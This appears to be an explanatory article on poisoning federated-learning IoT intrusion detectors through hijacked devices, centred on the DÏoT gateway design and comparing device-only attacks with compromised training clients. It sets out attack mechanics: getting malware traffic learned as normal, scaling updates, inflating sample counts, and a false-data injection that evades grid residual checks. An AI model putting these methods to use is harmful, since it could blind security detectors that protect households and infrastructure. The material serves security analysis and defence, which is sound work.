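# Poisoning federated IoT learning through compromised devices that do not train the model

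## How gateways learn from the traffic of IoT devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate machines hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each machine trains its own copy of the model and sends the result to a central server, which averages the copies into a shared model and sends that back. Researchers at Google proposed the method for mobile phones in 2016, and others have since adapted it to the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes cameras, smart plugs, sensors and other appliances that connect to a network. One common use is intrusion detection, in which software monitors the appliances' traffic and raises an alarm when one behaves as if infected with malware.

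Poisoning means corrupting a model while it trains. Much of the research on poisoning in federated learning assumes that the attacker controls one of the machines that do the training. In many IoT systems, the devices that produce the data don't train the model, and a home gateway does it for them. An attacker who has taken over only a camera can therefore still choose some of the gateway's training data.

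### Three roles and one round of training

A federated IoT system of this kind has three types of machines. A *device* is an appliance or sensor that produces data but does not train a model. A *training client*, often a home router or other gateway, collects samples from nearby devices and trains a local model on them. An *aggregation server* combines the clients' models into one.

Federated learning originally involved only clients and a server. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the method, the phone that held the photographs and typed messages also did the training. A smart plug usually has too little memory and computing power for that, so the gateway does the training instead. Current designs keep this layout. In *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning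 with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026), gateways record the traffic of nearby devices, train on it and report to a server.

Training proceeds in rounds, which Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things*, break into four steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients.
2. It sends them the parameters of the current shared model, the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output.
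3. Each client adjusts those parameters on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that each reduce the model's error on a small batch of samples.
4. The clients send their adjusted parameters back, and the server combines them into the shared model for the next round.

The usual way of combining them is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues defined as a weighted mean:

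$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns in the round, $n_k$ for the number of samples it trained on, and $n$ for the total across all $K$ clients. Each client's parameters are weighted in proportion to its number of samples.

Suppose three gateways train a model of one camera type on 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 packets, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return the values 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90 for some parameter, the shared value is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.30. The outlying 0.90 moves the result only a little. If the cameras behind the last gateway produce 10,000 packets and everything else stays the same, that gateway's weight rises to 10/19, a little over half, and the shared value rises to about 0.58. Where a system counts packets as samples, a device that sends more traffic gives its gateway more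 influence over the shared model.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from different random starting points, and the average performed far worse than either network. When both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, the average performed better than either. The server therefore begins every round by sending out one common model.

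The server never receives the samples. This gives the method its privacy advantage, but it also means the server cannot inspect a client's data to find out why its parameters have changed. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

### DÏoT, a detector that trains on gateways

In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) built an intrusion detector that was, as far as they knew, the first anomaly detector for network attacks to use federated learning. Its training clients are "Security Gateways", the access points through which the devices in a home or small office reach the internet. A large provider such as Microsoft or Google could run the aggregation server as a service.

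Gateways train DÏoT on the ordinary traffic of devices, and it flags large departures from that traffic as signs of infection. It can therefore catch malware that nobody has described before, without a list of known attacks. Since no person labels the samples as good or bad, the training traffic defines what counts as normal.

Each type of device has its own model. The gateway identifies the type of a new device, using an existing method that takes about 30 minutes and is right 98.2% of the time, and then fetches the model for that type from the server. The 33 devices in the study fell into 23 types. Some types are broad, and one includes a D-Link door sensor, motion sensor, siren, smart plug and water sensor because their communications look alike. The designers also tried a single model for all devices. It detected slightly more attacks than the separate models (97.2% against 95.6%) but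 gave a false alarm on 0.67% of the harmless traffic windows, which would have meant about eight false alarms a day in their test homes.

The model does not read packets directly. The gateway reduces each packet to seven characteristics, all of which come from its header:

- its direction, incoming or outgoing
- the type of the local port (system, user or dynamic)
- the type of the remote port
- its length, sorted into one of the eight commonest lengths for that device type or a ninth bin for all others
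- its TCP flags, the markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection
- the protocols it uses
- the time since the previous packet, in three bins

Each distinct combination of the seven gets its own symbol, so a stretch of traffic becomes a string of symbols. The detection problem then resembles one in language modelling, where a program estimates how likely each word is given the words before it.

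DÏoT uses the order of packets to detect malicious traffic, because single symbols do not separate it from harmless traffic. On an Edimax smart plug, for example, normal packets and packets from the Mirai malware shared several symbols. DÏoT analyzes the order with a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items. The network assigns a probability to each symbol based on the previous 20. A plug's traffic is easy to predict when it reports its status in the same short exchange every few minutes, and scanning or flooding breaks this pattern.

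The alarm rule has two thresholds. A packet is anomalous if the model gave its symbol a probability below 0.01. A single anomalous packet does not raise an alarm, because harmless traffic also contains unusual packets that the model has not learned. The gateway raises an alarm only when more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

A window may tolerate fewer than 125 malicious packets, because the network predicts each packet from the ones before it, and an unfamiliar packet disturbs the predictions that follow. In one recording from the Edimax plug, two malicious packets received probabilities below 0.0001, and the harmless packet right after them received less than 0.000001. A few strange packets can therefore push a larger number under the threshold. The number a window tolerates in practice has to be measured.

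### What the tests measured

The designers tested DÏoT against Mirai, malware that breaks into IoT devices through default passwords and joins them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that floods its victims with traffic. Mirai was a sensible choice and still is. Its source code leaked in 2016, and criminals still build new botnets on it, as Poireault (2026) reported in August in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. The security company Zscaler found that Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct IoT malware payloads it observed in the year to August 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*.

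Five of the 33 devices were vulnerable to Mirai: two D-Link cameras, two Edimax plugs and a Ubiquiti router. The researchers infected all five in a laboratory and recorded about 22 million packets, most of them from flooding attacks. The harmless traffic came from laboratory recordings of all 33 devices and a week of recordings from 14 devices in use in people's homes.

The headline results are a detection rate of 95.6%, an average delay of 257 milliseconds and no false alarms on the week of home traffic. The detection rate varied a good deal with what the malware was doing:

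| Stage of the Mirai infection | Packets per second | Windows detected | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby, waiting for commands | 0.05 | 33.3% | about 68 minutes |
| Pre-infection | 427 | 100% | 0.52 seconds |
| Infection | 721 | 93.5% | 0.27 seconds |
| Scanning for other victims | 753 | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| Flooding (denial of service) | 1,413 | 89.0% | 0.09 seconds |

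The 95.6% figure is the plain average of the four active stages and excludes standby, in which an infected device sends roughly one packet every 20 seconds. DÏoT is very good at detecting a device that has begun to attack but much weaker at detecting an infected device that sends almost no traffic. Misses hardly matter during high-traffic attacks, because a flooding device fills more than five windows a second and DÏoT can usually detect the attack in the next window.

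The tests have other limitations. Nguyen and colleagues chose the two alarm thresholds partly by checking detection on the same Mirai recordings that later produced the 95.6%, so that figure does not measure detection of attacks new to the system. They saw no false alarms in some 9,100 windows from 14 devices, which is encouraging, but a provider with a million customers would need a far larger trial before promising the same. Mármol Campos and colleagues added that outsiders would find it hard to assess a system tested on data that was not public.

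Federated training reduced detection only slightly. A model trained centrally on all the data detected 95.6% of attacks, and one trained across 15 clients detected 94.1%, both without false alarms. The advantage of federated training was that each home had to supply little data. For the Edimax plugs, less than 25 hours of traffic was enough to bring false alarms to zero, and the designers calculated that ten gateways could each contribute two and a half hours. A light switch or a water sensor sends so little traffic that one household might wait a long time to collect enough, which is the main practical reason for pooling what gateways learn.

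### Retraining and two assumptions

A DÏoT model starts with random parameters, and the gateways retrain it regularly on the traffic they capture. They need to retrain it because more data makes it more accurate and because device behavior changes. For example, a firmware update can change a camera's traffic patterns, which the old model would then report as an attack.

During normal operation, the gateway checks traffic against the current model and also stores it for the next round of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, a later paper from largely the same group, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) add that traffic the model flags as anomalous stays out of the training data. The alarm rule therefore also filters what the model learns next, and any traffic that passes it becomes an example of normal behaviour.

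If many gateways report alarms for the same device type within a short time, the server can attribute them to a firmware update, cancel the alarms and start relearning the type's normal behavior. Because a fast-spreading infection would produce the same burst of alarms, the designers proposed that a human expert at the service confirm the cancellation. If an operator automated that confirmation to save money, the system could learn the traffic from a large outbreak as normal.

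DÏoT also rests on two assumptions that matter for everything about poisoning.

Manufacturers may ship IoT devices with security holes, but not with malware already inside, and attackers need some time to find and exploit the holes. Until then, the devices produce only legitimate traffic, and the gateways can learn a sound model from it. Training times are short, which supports the assumption that gateways can learn from a newly released product before it is compromised.

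The assumption that training traffic is clean is harder to maintain for a system that starts up in homes full of older equipment. Kamiguchi and Nishio point out that gateways often collect training traffic from networks where infected devices are already active, and they cite a Nokia report that put the infection rate in residential networks at 2% a month since 2019. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets that together had compromised more than three million IoT devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). These figures suggest that an attacker who wanted to poison a detector would have no shortage of devices, though they are not evidence that anyone has done so.

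Nguyen and colleagues assume that the gateway is never compromised. They compare it to a firewall or an antivirus program, because the network loses its protection once an attacker controls the gateway. They suggest guarding it with trusted hardware, which lets a remote party verify that the gateway is running the correct software.

This is a reasonable way to limit what a study has to cover, but as a description of home gateways in 2026 it needs checking for each product. Pogorelec reports that routers were the most frequent target in Zscaler's data and that IoT gateways came third, after cameras. Those figures count attempts that Zscaler blocked for its own customers, so they show which devices attackers target, not how often they succeed. The new botnet that Poireault described spreads partly through known flaws in Tenda, D-Link and NETGEAR routers. One of the five products that the DÏoT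 researchers infected was also a router, although their experiment used it as a monitored device.

### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

The two assumptions correspond to two ways an attacker can corrupt the shared model. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. For example, an infected camera could send a little scanning traffic while its gateway is collecting samples. The gateway would then run the correct training code on bad data and send the resulting update unaltered.

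*Model poisoning* corrupts the shared model by changing the model or the update itself. An attacker who controls the gateway could replace its trained parameters before they go to the server, regardless of what the devices sent. An attacker who controls only a hijacked camera cannot do this, because it requires control of a training client.

Either route can produce a *backdoor*, which makes the model commit an error the attacker has chosen on inputs the attacker has chosen, and handle everything else normally. The standard examples come from image recognition, where the attacker plants a small patch in some training pictures and the model then misclassifies any picture that contains the patch. In intrusion detection, the attacker does not need to add a mark, because the chosen inputs are the malware's own traffic. The detector has learned to accept this traffic as normal, but it still raises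 alarms about other attacks.

Backdoors are harder to notice than general damage. NIST observes that poisoning which degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in routine accuracy measurements. A detector with a backdoor for one botnet's scanning traffic can pass those measurements unless the test set contains that traffic.

Regular retraining gives the attacker repeated chances. NIST describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators often retrain detectors on fresh data because the readings drift as the plant ages. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later overlooks a real attack. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The documented cases it lists are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None involved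 federated learning or IoT devices, but in all three the operators kept updating a released system with material that outsiders could supply.

Nguyen and colleagues recognized that DÏoT had the same vulnerability. They considered the first round of training safe if the devices were clean, but warned that during retraining an adversary on a compromised device could try to corrupt the model until it accepted malicious traffic. They argued that this would be hard because a forged packet has to remain useful to the attacker, and changing even one of its seven characteristics can change what the packet does. This argument is stronger against an attacker who disguises malicious traffic to get it past the existing model than against one who leaves the traffic as it is and waits for the model to change, the approach Nguyen and colleagues tested in their 2020 experiment.

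The DÏoT paper proposed that gateways filter out suspicious samples before training. The researchers recognised that this would fail if a gateway's owner tampered with it, since nobody could then force the gateway to apply the filter. They then researched defences at the aggregation server, which receives only the clients' updates.

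## Where the devices that produce data are separate from the machines that train

In a *device-only attack*, the attacker controls some devices but no training client or server. In a *client compromise*, the attacker controls a training client, including its training code and the update it sends. The distinction matters only where devices and clients are separate machines, and in federated learning they may or may not be. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists IoT devices, institutions such as hospitals, and vehicles as possible clients. A hospital that trains a model may use data from thousands of machines, but a heart monitor that trains a model on its one patient's data is both device and client.

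### Five questions for each data stream

One client can learn from several data streams with different weaknesses, so it makes sense to assess them one at a time. For each stream, ask:

1. Who produces the sample? Include any relay or neighboring device that can change its content on the way.
2. Who labels it? The answer may be a person, a rule, the device itself or nobody.
3. Who trains on it?
4. Who can add a device?
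5. Does the client retrain automatically?

Whether a device-only attack is possible depends on whether the same machine produces the data and trains the model. An attacker who takes over a machine that does both can alter the update directly and has little need to tamper with the data. If the machines are separate, an attacker who controls only the data-producing device can alter only the samples it supplies.

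Many IoT systems do not label their training data. An anomaly detector such as DÏoT treats everything it stores for training as normal, so adding a sample to the training set in effect labels it normal. Other systems attach a label such as "benign" or "malicious" to each sample. If the device supplies that label, an attacker on the device controls both the sample and its label. Labels from an independent source make poisoning harder, though attackers can still look for correctly labeled samples that mislead the model.

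The more devices an attacker can add, the more of the training data they can control. If ten sensors send equal numbers of samples to an edge server and an attacker hijacks one, the attacker controls a tenth of the training data. If anyone can register a sensor and the attacker registers ten more, that share rises to 11 out of 20. How retraining is automated then affects how soon those samples reach the model and whether a person can check them first.

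*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of access to data. An attacker might be able to manipulate what a device sends, reach the raw data that the training machine uses, change the labels, or reach the finished training set. A hijacked handset gives the attacker only the first kind, but the poisoning attacks reviewed in the paper all require the ability to write to the training set. A hijacked device provides that ability for part of the training set whenever a client stores what devices send and learns from it without an independent check.

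A stream is therefore exposed if someone could control a device that produces its data without controlling the machine that trains on it, and if nobody independent of that device decides what the model learns from. By this rule, the six settings below differ considerably in design and in how far anyone has built them.

| Setting | Produces the data | Trains on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes and offices | Cameras, plugs, sensors | Gateway or router | Research prototypes and a laboratory testbed |
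| Electricity grids | Meters | Edge server for each area | Simulated |
| Factories | Sensors and radars | Edge server or fog node | Demonstrated on a stored dataset; another design not yet run |
| Roads | Vehicles, roadside sensors | Usually the vehicle, sometimes a roadside unit | Tested on datasets |
| Hospitals | Scanners, monitors, staff | Hospital server | Live research networks, mainly for scans |
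| Mobile networks | Phones, network equipment | Operator's analytics software | In the 5G standard and in open radio network designs |

### Gateways, meters and factory sensors

Home networks are the clearest case. Anyone with the Wi-Fi password can add a cheap smart plug, nobody labels its traffic, and in designs like DÏoT the gateway regularly retrains on that traffic. These designs are still research, and there appears to be no public account of a commercial home gateway that trains a shared model this way.

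The closest physical test is in *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (2026), which describes a network of only nine nodes: a coordinator, three routers, four edge devices and an attacker. All began with a model trained on one hour of normal traffic. The routers then trained on their local data and sent the resulting weights to the coordinator, which combined them. The experimenters launched their attacks, which redirected traffic to the wrong destinations, only after training on normal behavior. They showed that small routers can do the training, but they did not test what happens when an edge device misbehaves during training.

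Some studies separate the devices from the training machines but test attackers who control the training machines. In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021) consider clients who own IoT devices and train on their traffic. The data came from nine commercial products, recorded both clean and infected, but the attackers were clients who could tamper with model updates. Plain averaging of the updates was highly vulnerable to even one such client. This result is important for understanding client compromise, but it does not show how much damage the nine products could have done on their own.

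Smart meters also fit this pattern in one proposed design. *False Data Injection Attack Detection in Edge-based Smart Metering Networks* (Uddin, Rahman and Nguyen, 2024) proposes that an edge server train a model to detect false readings, using data from all the meters in its area, and send the model to the grid operator. In a simulation with five clients over 100 rounds, the average detection accuracy was reported as 88%. The simulation used a standard model grid with 14 nodes and 19 measurement points on its nodes and lines, which is quite different from a network of household meters. The paper's algorithm has the edge server collect the readings and train on them, but another passage places the training on the meters. Anyone assessing a real version would need to resolve this inconsistency first, because it determines whether a hijacked meter only supplies data or also trains the model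 as a client.

A utility might suppose that its existing checks already keep false readings out of the training set. Grid operators commonly estimate the state of the grid, such as its voltages, from many measurements at once and then look for readings that do not fit. Let $y$ be the measurements, $H$ a matrix that describes how the grid's state determines them, and $W$ the weight given to each measurement. In a linear approximation, the estimated state is

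$$\hat{v} = (H^{\top} W H)^{-1} H^{\top} W y$$

and the check looks at the size of the residual, $y - H\hat{v}$. Now suppose an attacker adds $Hc$ to the measurements, where $c$ is any error the attacker would like to see in the estimated state. The estimate shifts to $\hat{v} + c$, and the new residual is

$$(y + Hc) - H(\hat{v} + c) = y - H\hat{v}.$$

The residual does not change, so the false readings pass the check. The attacker needs to know $H$ and control every measurement that $Hc$ alters, so one hijacked meter is not enough. But if the utility labeled readings as clean for passing this check, a coordinated group of hijacked meters could get false data labeled as clean.

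Published designs for factories train the model on a machine near the sensors. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) describes an architecture on Amazon's cloud for predicting when industrial equipment will fail. Edge machines would retrain the model locally and upload only the changes in its weights. The designers prepared this process but did not run it, and they used synthetic sensor readings that imitate gradual wear.

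*Distributed Edge Analytics in Edge-Fog-Cloud Continuum* (2024) demonstrates this arrangement on a more sensitive task, judging whether a worker is at a safe distance in a workspace shared with robots. Fog nodes, which are small computers between the sensors and the cloud, train the model on radar data from the workspace. The demonstration assumed one sample per second and one training round per minute, so each node trained on 60 samples at a time, and no person could review the data between rounds. The samples came from a stored dataset of historical readings, so the experiment leaves open who would label new ones in a running factory. A plant operator has an advantage over a household in controlling who installs a sensor.

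### Vehicles and roadside units

In road traffic systems, vehicles usually train on the data they produce rather than sending it to a larger machine. *Federated Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2023), a survey, describes this design, in which roadside units pass on or combine the vehicles' models. A hijacked car is therefore a compromised client. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) assumes the same arrangement, and the attacking vehicles send poisoned model updates to the roadside unit.

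Roadside units can also do the training. In *FedRSU* (2024), each unit trains a model to estimate how objects in a scene move, using a training signal from the data themselves instead of human labels. If the unit's own sensors supply the data, a hijacked vehicle can influence the data only by how it moves, which is slow and conspicuous.

Detectors of false traffic messages are more exposed. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration in Basic Safety Messages, and the detectors try to recognize false ones. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports that existing detectors train either in the cloud or in vehicles and roadside units, and warns that both kinds are open to data poisoning. A roadside unit that learns from passing vehicles' messages meets every condition for a device-only attack, unless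 the labels come from something other than the messages.

Even a vehicle that trains its own detector learns partly from messages sent by other vehicles. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with a public dataset of such messages. Their attacker altered 10% of the benign training samples to resemble malicious ones but left the labels unchanged. The models' accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed, but they accepted more malicious messages with the same altered features as the number of compromised vehicles grew.

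The experiment shows that a sample can be harmful even when its label looks correct. The simulated attacker edited the stored features inside compromised vehicles and used knowledge of the malicious samples there, so the experiment does not show that a car could carry out the attack by radio alone. A car that could only broadcast would have to produce the same features through its messages, and some of those features depend on what neighboring vehicles observe.

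Vehicle networks have the most developed controls on who can add a device. The vehicles in *FedTrident* (2026) enroll through a public key infrastructure, which issues each one cryptographic credentials. Authorities can identify a misbehaving vehicle despite its pseudonym and revoke its credentials. This makes it hard to register many fake vehicles, but it does little about a real vehicle that malware has taken over. The 2021 study of connected vehicles notes that false messages are hard to stop because they may come from a legitimate vehicle with valid credentials.

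### Hospitals

Federated learning is closer to practical use in hospitals than in any of the settings above, but few studies report real-world deployment. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites a count of 107 health-care studies, of which ten reported real-world deployment in distributed clinical settings. It also distinguishes installing the software from training with it. The German network RACOON had installed its platform at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used six sites and 582 annotated lung scans. The largest exception, the FeTS project, trained across 71 sites and 6,314 cases.

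In these networks the hospital is the client, and the machines that produce the data are separate from it. Manual labeling limits what a hijacked scanner could do. When specialists select and annotate a few hundred scans, they look at each image before it is used, so scans do not pass automatically into the next round of training. The annotators might well miss a subtle alteration, but the attacker cannot get more corrupted images into training simply by sending more data.

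A bedside monitor that continuously fed a hospital's model would be much more exposed. The closest published use is predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because such models usually rely on vital signs. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026) trained on real clinical data from three large hospitals and found the method feasible, but it did not run a service that retrains itself on incoming readings.

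Wearable monitors may not share this weakness. In *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026), small edge devices train the model on heart signals, and the raw signals never leave the devices. The study ran on physical hardware, which suggests that, for some uses, a device's limited computing power is becoming less of a reason to move training to a gateway.

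### Phones and mobile networks

Mobile networks are the one setting where the separated design is part of an international standard. A 5G core network contains a Network Data Analytics Function, software that collects data from across the network and makes predictions for other parts of it. Release 18 of the standard added federated learning among several of these functions, according to NTT DOCOMO's *Special Articles on 3GPP Release 18 Standardization Activities (2)*. 3GPP's *6.2C Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs*, an early version of the text, describes the usual training rounds, with one analytics function as the server and others as the clients. The rounds continue until they reach a limit or the model's error falls below a threshold.

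The clients here belong to the operator, but phones supply part of the data. 3GPP's *4 Reference architecture for data collection and reporting* defines a standard way for phone apps to send data to the analytics function through an intermediary. Anyone who buys a phone and a subscription can therefore add a device, and a network may have millions of such devices.

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) warns that an unauthorized client could harm the shared model, and calls for the server to be authorized to include each client and for each client to be authorized to join the training. These requirements address unauthorized clients, but an authorized client that trains honestly on false data from phones would meet all of them.

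Federated learning has stayed in the standard. ETSI's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024) is the official European edition of the Release 18 analytics specification, and the later architecture text in School of Specs' *23.501v20.2.0* still lists federated learning among the analytics function's abilities. But a standard describes what equipment may do, and an operator can leave the feature off, so these documents are not evidence that any network trains this way on live data.

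The Open Radio Access Network, or O-RAN, raises the same problem closer to the antenna. It divides the base station into components that different vendors can supply and adds software controllers that use machine learning, for instance to choose the best cell for each phone. Habler and colleagues describe training as taking place in these controllers, while the units nearer the antenna only run trained models. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Telemetry to Intelligence* that training usually takes place a level higher, in the management layer, because that layer has a view of the whole network.

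The phone produces measurements but does not train any models. Habler and colleagues count it among the possible attackers and note that the model's decisions also affect the phone, so its owner can observe whether a manipulation had any effect. Mayhoub and colleagues list botnets of compromised phones as a threat that could poison the models' data, but do not report that this has happened. Habler and colleagues did demonstrate an attack on the cell-selection model, but it used altered inputs to cause errors after the model had been trained.

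Much of this training is centralized rather than federated. A device-only attack is still possible, because it only needs a machine that learns from data other machines send. In a centralized system, the poisoned samples go directly into the shared model's training set, but the server's owner can inspect them.

### When each device trains its own model

In many federated IoT designs, the devices that produce data also train the model. In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) simulated IoT devices that trained an intrusion detector and sent their updates to an edge server. The malicious devices mislabeled their own training data and could also try to force honest devices offline. Both attacks require control of a device that trains the model.

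In their main result, accuracy fell from 94.18% to 30.04% when seven of ten participating devices were malicious and the data differed from device to device. The figure depends heavily on when the run stopped, because accuracy swung from round to round and was 93.99% one round earlier. With three malicious devices out of ten, accuracy ended at 94.00%, almost the same as without an attack. The experiment shows that a malicious majority can make a model unstable, which is very different from what one hijacked camera could do to a gateway.

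In *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT*, Famera, Shukla and Bhunia (2023) ran another simulation of this kind, using recorded traffic from smart switches, locks, lights and fans. They imitated poisoning by changing one client's labels so that malicious packets from a particular port counted as benign. In a real system of this design, an attacker would need access to the device's stored labels, which an outsider who could only send it packets would not have.

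Such an outsider can still do harm in some cases. In *FetFIDS* (2025), every node monitors the packets that flow through the network and trains on the data it collects. A hijacked lamp could send packets past an uncompromised camera, which would add them to its local data. As with a gateway, the attacker influences only the camera's inputs, and its training software remains intact. The effect again depends on the labels. If the camera's owner correctly labels the packets as malicious, they may even improve the detector.

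The third question, about who trains, should therefore also cover whether a device that trains its own model gets its samples only from its own sensors or also from other machines. To corrupt a heart monitor's training data, an attacker has to interfere with the signal from one patient's body. If a device instead collects its training data from a shared network, the attacker can corrupt that data through any other machine on the network.

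### How often devices and routers fall to attackers

Device-only attacks matter because devices are easy to hijack. The botnets dismantled in March 2026 contained millions of them. According to Famera and colleagues, Mirai hijacked devices using only a list of 60 username and password pairs, from which it tried ten at random.

It is much less clear that the gateway is safer. Routers drew even more attacks than cameras in Zscaler's data, but those were blocked attempts, which don't show how often either is infected. Answering the question would require infection rates for gateways and the devices behind them, measured in the same homes. Until someone publishes those rates, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker who can infect many cameras can also infect some routers. A home system therefore needs separate assessments for hijacked devices and hijacked gateways.

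The assumption that the trainer is safe is more plausible where a professional operator runs the client in its own facilities, as in a hospital or a mobile network. But even in mobile networks, Habler and colleagues point out, outsiders could use a supply-chain attack to get in through the developers and suppliers of O-RAN software, some of whom have full access to the training data and the model.

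There is no confirmed real-world case of someone poisoning a federated IoT system through its devices. Wan, Qu and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers for *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023) and knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on federated learning over wireless networks, by any route. One of their examples of the danger was a fault in Canon printers that exposed Wi-Fi settings, an ordinary security flaw unrelated to model training. Their statement is three years old and cannot rule out later or unreported cases. Because backdoors are hard to notice, an operator could also have a poisoned detector without knowing it. However, few of the systems described here are in regular use, so attackers have had few targets so far.

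## What an attacker can do with devices alone, compared with control of a training client

An attacker who controls a training client can do everything a device-only attacker can, since the client can run its normal training code on poisoned data. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to expect model poisoning to be the more effective attack.

In a system such as DÏoT, the two attackers compare as follows:

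| Power | Device-only attack | Client compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing samples | Only what the device can send and the gateway stores | The whole local training set |
| Setting labels | "Normal" only, and only for traffic that raises no alarm | Any label |
| Seeing the shared model | No, though blocked traffic gives a hint | Yes, whenever the client takes part |
| Scaling the update | No | Yes, up to any limit the server enforces |
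| Changing the loss or learning rate | No | Yes |
| Dataset size | Can send more samples | Can report any number |
| Timing | Chooses when to send samples | Can also change its update from round to round |

The clearest difference is that an attacker who controls a gateway, which trains the model, can scale up the change it sends. Suppose a gateway has weight $w$ in the average and sends a change $\Delta$ to the model's parameters. If the other gateways send no change, the shared model moves by $w\Delta$. A compromised gateway with a weight of 0.1 can multiply its change by ten and move the shared model by the full $\Delta$. If the attacker has hijacked only a camera, an honest gateway with the same weight trains on the camera's traffic and sends its change unscaled, so averaging cuts it to a tenth.

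False dataset sizes have a similar effect, because federated averaging weights each client by its reported sample count without checking it. In the earlier example of three gateways, the smallest could raise its weight from a tenth to more than half by reporting 10,000 packets instead of 1,000. The camera behind it can give the gateway the same weight only by actually sending 9,000 more packets, which an honest gateway can count and limit.

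A compromised device gives the attacker some control over timing. It can stay quiet for months and then send its samples while the gateway is collecting data for retraining. However, it can't see how the last training round changed the model. At best, if the gateway blocks the traffic it flags, the attacker can tell which packets the model still treats as anomalous. A compromised training client can read the new parameters and adjust its next update to them.

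### Who supplies the label

Much of the research on data poisoning is about label flipping, in which the attacker keeps the samples and changes their labels. Whether a compromised device can do this depends on who assigns the labels.

Storing a sample for an anomaly detector in effect labels it benign, so the device can supply only that label. A hijacked camera can get scanning traffic accepted as normal, but it can't mark another camera's normal traffic as malicious. This suits an attacker who wants the detector to overlook a botnet, but one who wants false alarms would have to cause them indirectly. DÏoT's predicted probabilities for the next packet add up to one, so if the model learns to expect the attacker's packets, it assigns less probability to ordinary ones.

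DÏoT also gives the device finer control over training. DÏoT's model learns to predict the next packet from earlier ones, so the correct output for each training example is the packet that came next. For outgoing traffic, the device produces both the input and the correct output.

In a supervised system, someone other than the attacker usually labels the samples, so the attacker cannot simply flip labels. The attacker would have to rely on correctly labeled samples that still do harm, as in the vehicle experiment by Sagduyu and colleagues, or on mistakes the labeler makes consistently.

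In some supervised systems, the source of the data also chooses its label. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organization's spam filter, which hostile users can corrupt by marking spam as legitimate. Similarly, an attacker who controls a factory sensor that reports its own fault status could mislabel the sensor's data.

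### What honest training prevents and what it hides

A gateway trains by following the gradient, the direction of parameter change that most quickly reduces the error on its samples. The attacker chooses some of those samples but can produce only the gradients that valid samples give.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data can make it 50. A compromised client can write 50 into its update directly. Classifiers have a similar limit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the model's score for class $j$ is

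$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to the class, and $y_j$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others. The result always lies between −1 and 1. It also shrinks toward zero as the model learns the sample, so poison loses force once it has worked, while a tampered update can keep pushing as hard as the attacker likes.

A sample also typically has far fewer adjustable values than a model has parameters. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) make this comparison in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values. DÏoT is much more restrictive because it reduces each packet to one symbol from a limited set, so an attacker's fine adjustments can be lost at the gateway.

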